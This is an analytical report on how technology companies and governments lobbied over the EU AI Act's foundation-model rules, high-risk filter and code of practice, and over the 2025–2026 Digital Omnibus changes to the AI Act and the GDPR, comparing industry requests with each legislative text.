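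At a Council working group on 9 November, Germany, France and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, attributes this to pressure from national AI companies. The following day Parliament's team walked out of a negotiating meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that on leaving the room he would have put the chance of an agreement at ten per cent at best (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

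The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" as their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the governments' main reason was that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". They also wanted the code to cover small developers as well as large ones. The Decoder reported their concern that a code for the big American companies alone would make customers trust smaller European firms less. Habeck had made the economic case in October, saying that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

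An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war". A few days earlier, Benifei had said that negotiators might have to leave the details to later decisions, but that Parliament did not want this. The three countries were in a strong bargaining position because they contain almost half of the EU's population and could have blocked the law in the Council with one more government's support.

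### The December deal

The negotiators reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks. The rules for models bind their providers, so the three governments did not get the self-regulation they had proposed. But providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, which preserves part of their proposal.

All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. They must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's chart of the duties, shows that free open-source models are exempt from these last two duties. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that Macron had lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral. The exemption does not cover models with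 "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also test them (including by deliberately attacking them), reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure.

CEO objected that GPT-4 was the only model above this threshold at the time. That was a fair criticism of the law's immediate reach, but a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computing power.

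Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited the late negotiations with "significant improvements". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal during the negotiations, and reported that people involved had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing justified the question, but the two companies' known demands differed. In its October paper, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, while the governments that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied were trying to remove them.

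The hope of building European rivals to the American companies soon faded outside France. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 well-funded start-ups in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models. The Act's rules for AI models did not apply until August 2025, so the cost of complying with them is unlikely to have been the main cause of these setbacks.

### The high-risk filter

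Companies also wanted exceptions to the list of high-risk uses. The Commission's proposal classified every AI system intended for a listed use as high-risk. Uber complained that the list covered all AI in employment without a case-by-case assessment. The complaint has some merit, because a program that tidies the layout of CVs does much less harm when it fails than one that rejects applicants.

Both the Council and Parliament had accepted some exception to the high-risk category before the trilogue began. The Council left out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament limited the category to systems that posed a significant risk, but required providers who considered their systems harmless to notify a national authority, which then had three months to respond. Microsoft supported Parliament's approach except for the notification. It suggested that companies keep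 the assessment and show it to the authorities on request, because the authorities lacked the staff to handle notifications.

In Access Now's *Joint statement*, more than a hundred organisations asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's version. They objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They predicted that authorities would lack the resources to check these decisions, and that careful developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones. Equinet (2023), the network of national equality bodies, made the same request together with Europe's human rights institutions.

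During the trilogue the Commission proposed a filter with three conditions, any of which would let a provider judge its own system not high-risk. Parliament's lawyers criticised the proposal in a paper dated 13 October 2023, writing that it left "wide room to producers to decide autonomously" and seemed to conflict with the purpose of the Act. CEO and others describe the paper as a legal opinion. But when Schmalenberger requested a copy, Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued only an informal "non-paper", not a formal opinion (*The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, 2023). According to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, Parliament's lead negotiators still kept the filter, with some revisions.

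The final law exempts a system for a listed use from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work. A system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. Apart from the registration and profiling rules, this is close to what Microsoft requested.

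### The final text against the three baselines

The table compares industry's requests with the Commission's proposal, the European Parliament's (2024) amendments in the Official Journal, and the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Union, 2024). Where a fine has two figures, the higher one applies to large companies. Percentages are of annual worldwide turnover.

| Provision | Commission proposal, 2021 | Industry request | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
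|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | None | Duties only for companies that deploy models; later, duties only for the most capable models | All foundation models: assess and reduce risks, document, register | All models: documentation (with an open-source exemption) and copyright duties. Systemic-risk models: also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Independent testing of models | None | Remove references to independent experts | Independent experts named as one method | Testing required; a recital mentions internal or independent external testing. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model |
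| Copyright disclosure | None | Delete it | Public summary of copyrighted training data | Public summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy |
| High-risk filter | None | Companies assess their own systems and show the result on request | Provider notifies an authority, which has three months to respond | Provider decides under four conditions, registers the system and shows the assessment on request |
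| Maximum fine for banned uses | €30 million or 6% | None in the papers CEO quotes | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Maximum fine for model providers | None | None in the papers CEO quotes; three governments wanted no sanctions at first | €10 million or 2% for most breaches | €15 million or 3% |

The AI Act's duties on models are all new compared with earlier EU law, which had no rules specifically for AI models. Compared with the Commission's proposal, the final law is stricter on models and banned uses but looser on which systems count as high-risk. It also lowers the maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules from four per cent of turnover to three.

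Industry did better when the final Act is compared with Parliament's position. Providers of models below the systemic-risk threshold no longer have to assess and reduce risks, the articles on providers' own duties no longer mention independent experts, and a provider using the filter need not wait for an authority's reply. But the companies failed to remove the copyright summary, which now covers all training content instead of only copyrighted works. They also failed to keep text out of the labelling rules. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires providers to mark synthetic text as well as images, audio and video.

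In November 2023, before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) concluded that the big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the requirements that foundation models needed. The final text supports this for the filter and mostly for independent testing, but not for the model rules as a whole. In March 2024, CEO and two other watchdogs still described general-purpose AI as "largely exempted" from the Act (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). That is roughly true of smaller models, whose developers have only documentation and copyright duties, but much less true of the largest models, which come mainly from the companies CEO was writing about. The relief from risk assessment mostly benefited smaller developers, including the European start-ups.

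The technology industry reached the opposite conclusion from CEO. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, presented a study by the law professor Martin Ebers, who found that the Act would lead to overregulation and unjustified compliance costs. The study mainly criticises the high-risk rules. CCIA has as much of a stake in the debate as CEO does.

Academic research has not settled how much of the outcome was due to lobbying. *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's thesis on the five largest American technology companies and the Council, describes the scholarly work on the subject as limited. Padeiro interviewed Council policymakers but assumed from the outset that the companies had influence, so the thesis does not test whether they did. A better study would compare the lobby papers with each successive draft of the AI Act, as Hildén did for the GDPR.

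## The code of practice and the reopening of both laws, 2024–2026

### Filling in the AI Act

When the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, makers of general-purpose models were still waiting for a code of practice that would show them how to meet their new duties, and makers of high-risk systems were waiting for technical standards. Companies had a large role in drafting both.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead work on the code. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of models with systemic risk.

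In April 2025 CEO and LobbyControl alleged that the model makers had privileged access. The experts held separate workshops with these companies, while civil society groups mostly attended large online meetings where they could post written questions and vote on them. The two watchdogs also objected that the drafts had moved large-scale discrimination from the risks every provider must assess to an optional list.

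Legislators wrote some of this inequality into the Act. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite model providers to help draw up a code, whereas civil society groups may only "support the process". Companies would also have had leverage even without extra meetings, because a voluntary code has to be one they will sign.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied for self-regulation in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show compliance in some other way. Meta's refusal is some evidence that lobbying had not removed all the substance from the code.

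The standards matter because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows them. The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of their joint AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. Industry engineers dominate the writing of most product standards, usually for good reason, but these standards also cover issues such as discrimination. The committee missed its 2025 deadline.

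### The pause campaign and the Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and the duties on models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause.

American companies also wanted a delay, and the Trump administration supported them. Meta told the Commission that it was "critical to first pause" the Act's implementation and enforcement. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope asked for at least 12 months between the publication of the standards and the start of the high-risk rules.

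In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus. The package contained one draft law amending the AI Act and another amending the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive (which requires consent for most cookies) and other data laws.

Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's wording, article by article, with passages from industry papers. Most of the papers were submissions to the Commission's consultation. Others came from Germany's lobby register or correspondence with governments.

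The closest match concerns the public register of AI systems. Dot Europe, an association whose members include big technology companies, asked the Commission to stop requiring providers to register systems that they themselves judge not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed deleting that requirement.

The Commission's proposal on personal data matches DigitalEurope's request nearly as closely. DigitalEurope wanted the law to state that pseudonymised data are not personal data when the recipient "cannot reasonably re-identify individuals". Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that had no means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

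Other matches are weaker. Google wanted to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse when the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection, a change the German government had requested in a position paper. On automated decisions, the watchdogs themselves concluded that lobbying by insurers, rather than technology companies, seemed to have been decisive.

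The comparison is biased because it shows the requests that the Commission met but doesn't count those it rejected. The Commission's wording can also resemble a company's because both drew on the same source. The Commission presented its definition of personal data as a codification of a September 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, although data protection authorities objected that it went further than the judgment. On AI training, CCIA asked lawmakers to make binding a position that regulators had already taken in a non-binding opinion. The comparison shows that companies asked first and got much of what they asked for, but it can't show what the Commission, which was already committed to cutting regulation, would have proposed without them.

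The companies did little to contest the findings. The Business and Human Rights Centre asked Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the allegations but received no reply, and CCIA declined to comment. DigitalEurope rejected CEO's claims about a different law, the planned Digital Fairness Act.

Later texts are a better test than the proposal alone, so the table's last column gives the final law for the three AI Act provisions and the Council's October 2026 negotiating position for the three data protection provisions.

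| Provision | Industry request | Commission proposal, 2025 | Latest text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | At least 12 months after standards appear | Linked to the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as final deadlines | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Registration of systems that providers judge not high-risk | Abolish | Abolish | Kept, with less information required |
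| Sensitive data used to detect bias | Allow for all AI systems and models | Allow beyond high-risk systems | Allowed for other systems and models where strictly necessary |
| Definition of personal data | Exclude pseudonymised data that the recipient cannot trace to a person | Exclude data that the company holding them cannot trace to a person | Existing definition kept; new rules on pseudonymisation |
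| Personal data in AI training | Confirm legitimate interest as a legal basis | Confirmed in a new article | Confirmed, with a right to object |
| Cookies | Move the rules to the GDPR, or widen the exemptions from consent | Move most of them to the GDPR; websites must respect choices set in the browser | Rules stay in the ePrivacy Directive with wider exemptions; no browser setting |

### The amended AI Act

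The European Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU approved it on 29 June. They signed it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July, which is its official date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

It postpones the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay will also permanently exempt more systems, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply may keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly.

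The law also adds two bans that the Commission had not proposed, one on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems for making child sexual abuse material. A provider of a general image generator breaks the law if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

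The duties on general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, kept their dates, but the duty to train staff was weakened. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that employees working with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, concludes that the law rolled back nothing already in force, which is true of the model duties but not of the training duty.

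### Lobbying or late standards?

Legislators said they delayed the rules because standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. This was a real problem, since a hospital supplier can't easily prove that its software is accurate enough for the law if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. The scope of the delay also fits this explanation quite well. The pause campaign had asked to delay both the high-risk rules and the duties on models, but legislators delayed only the high-risk rules, where standards were missing, and not the duties on models, where companies already had a code to follow.

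However, the standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission refused a pause. By November the deadline was closer and the standards were still not ready, which may have been enough to change its mind. But European companies, American companies and the US government had all pressed for a delay in the meantime. Their lobbying probably affected when the Commission backed a delay and what else it put in the package, while the missing standards gave it a reason that governments and MEPs could accept.

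Late standards explain much less about the rest of the law. They were no reason to relax the rules on staff training or to let more companies process sensitive data to look for bias, as Google had asked. Legislators also moved machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery rules, but they did so to avoid overlap, not because standards were late. That change clearly benefits manufacturers, many of which are European.

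The technology companies also lost on registration, where the watchdogs had found the closest match between the companies' requests and the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Anyone who looked only at the Commission's proposal would have counted this as an industry success.

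### The GDPR in the Council

The data protection part of the package moved more slowly. Cyprus chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, and by February governments had turned against the new definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

In March Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official. Ruby had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals and asked whether the official had time to discuss it. LobbyControl and CEO revealed the email on 28 October in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, by Duffy (2026) with Bram Vranken. The email is good evidence that Meta disliked the Cypriot text, but weaker evidence that Meta had special access, since a draft had leaked in February. It does not show what the official did next.

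Cyprus presented a revised compromise on 27 May, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported. In a June letter, Check My Ads (2026), CEO, EDRi and other rights groups urged governments to protect the progress made so far. But governments still disagreed about cookies, trade secrets and the reporting of cyber incidents, and the Cypriot presidency ended without a Council position.

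Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, took over the Council presidency in July. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Duffy describes this as a reversal in which Ireland, with German support, restored many of the Commission's proposals and weakened some of the remaining safeguards. This description fits the AI training clause much better than the definition of personal data, which stayed as it was. But Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's new rules on pseudonymisation are also meant to make AI training easier.

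Rudl reports that Germany, together with Austria and Estonia, voted against the Council position, partly because it wanted an impact assessment first. This complicates the watchdogs' account of Germany's role, but both accounts may be right, since a government can back the AI clause and still reject the package as a whole.

The technology companies' clearest gain in the Council was on cookie rules. The Commission had proposed letting people refuse tracking once, in their browser, and requiring websites to respect that choice for at least six months. It was the only proposal in the package that civil society groups welcomed. Germany and France opposed it as a danger to European business. In June, Ingo Dachwitz reported in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage that Google sided with Germany and that the Council was preparing to delete the proposal after intensive lobbying. The Council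 then deleted it and widened the exemptions from consent to include audience measurement and device security. Google had wanted the cookie rules moved to the GDPR or, failing that, wider exemptions.

Critics doubt that Ireland was a neutral chair. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) describes Irish policymakers attending a Google reception in Brussels while protesters stood outside. Tech Policy Press' *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda Is Really Set* replies that Ireland's digital priorities closely follow those of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and that its regulator has imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines. The reply is persuasive about where the agenda came from, but the Cypriot presidency inherited the same Commission proposal and moved further from it, so the chair evidently had some room to choose.

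### The case for and against the changes

Supporters of the changes argue that unclear and overlapping rules cost European companies money without making anyone safer. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said that the Council's text would cut compliance costs and boost innovation. CCIA wants one binding EU-wide rule on AI training, and Dot Europe argues that models need sensitive data to be accurate and fair, particularly in healthcare. Martin Ebers's earlier criticism of the high-risk rules supports the same case. Stan (2026) writes in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July 2026 industry was complaining that the reforms were too slow.

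The main case against the Council's clause comes from noyb, a privacy group in Vienna chaired by Max Schrems, one of the activists behind LobbyPlag. The GDPR already lets a company use personal data for a legitimate interest, unless people's rights outweigh it. noyb's statement *AI* (2026) argues that the clause would decide this question in advance in favour of AI companies, even for old chats and social media posts. The right to object, which the Council presents as a safeguard, already exists. noyb also expects the benefits to go mainly to American companies, because few European ones have comparable data or capital.

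noyb's economic argument is a problem for anyone defending the clause as help for European industry. It applies less well to the whole package, because a small European manufacturer may gain more from a simpler AI Act than Google does. The technologist Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that EU rules have become too complex but finds that only a few of the Commission's data proposals simplify anything, while more of them would work against its own aims. The lawyer Lokke Moerel likewise thinks that the original AI training clauses would create more problems than they solve.

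### Parliament and the position in December 2026

The companies were also lobbying Parliament, where the far right had gained seats in 2024. The watchdogs counted one meeting between Meta and far-right MEPs in the previous term and 38 between the 2024 election and January 2026. Aura Salla, who ran Meta's EU lobbying before becoming a conservative MEP, is one of the rapporteurs on the data protection changes. Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* cites Meta's campaign against EU digital rules.

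On 12 October noyb published grades for more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy proposals, much as LobbyPlag had done in 2013. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) subtracts the number of amendments that would reduce privacy from the number that would increase it. The *Data Privacy Ranking* on the project's GDPR-OMNIBUS website gives the conservative European People's Party (EPP) by far the lowest score, −224, followed by the ECR group with −64. The Greens have the highest, +17.

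The EPP also ranks last by ratio, which corrects for the disadvantage these raw totals give a large group that tables many amendments. It tabled about ten amendments reducing privacy for each one increasing it, compared with fewer than four for the ECR and two for the far-right Patriots. The EPP had no recorded surge of meetings with Meta like the far right's, so the number of meetings is a poor guide to how MEPs act.

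Across all political groups, noyb rated about 2.4 amendments as reducing privacy for each one it rated as increasing it, compared with 1.3 in LobbyPlag's 2013 ratings. Both sets of ratings come from campaigners, and they aren't strictly comparable, because MEPs in 2013 were amending a proposal to strengthen the law and in 2026 they were amending one to loosen it. noyb also ranks resistance to the Commission's plans separately, and the liberal Renew group holds five of the top ten places in that ranking despite an overall score of zero.

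In early December 2026 the GDPR changes were still proposals. Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027, and trilogue negotiations with the Council could not begin before then.
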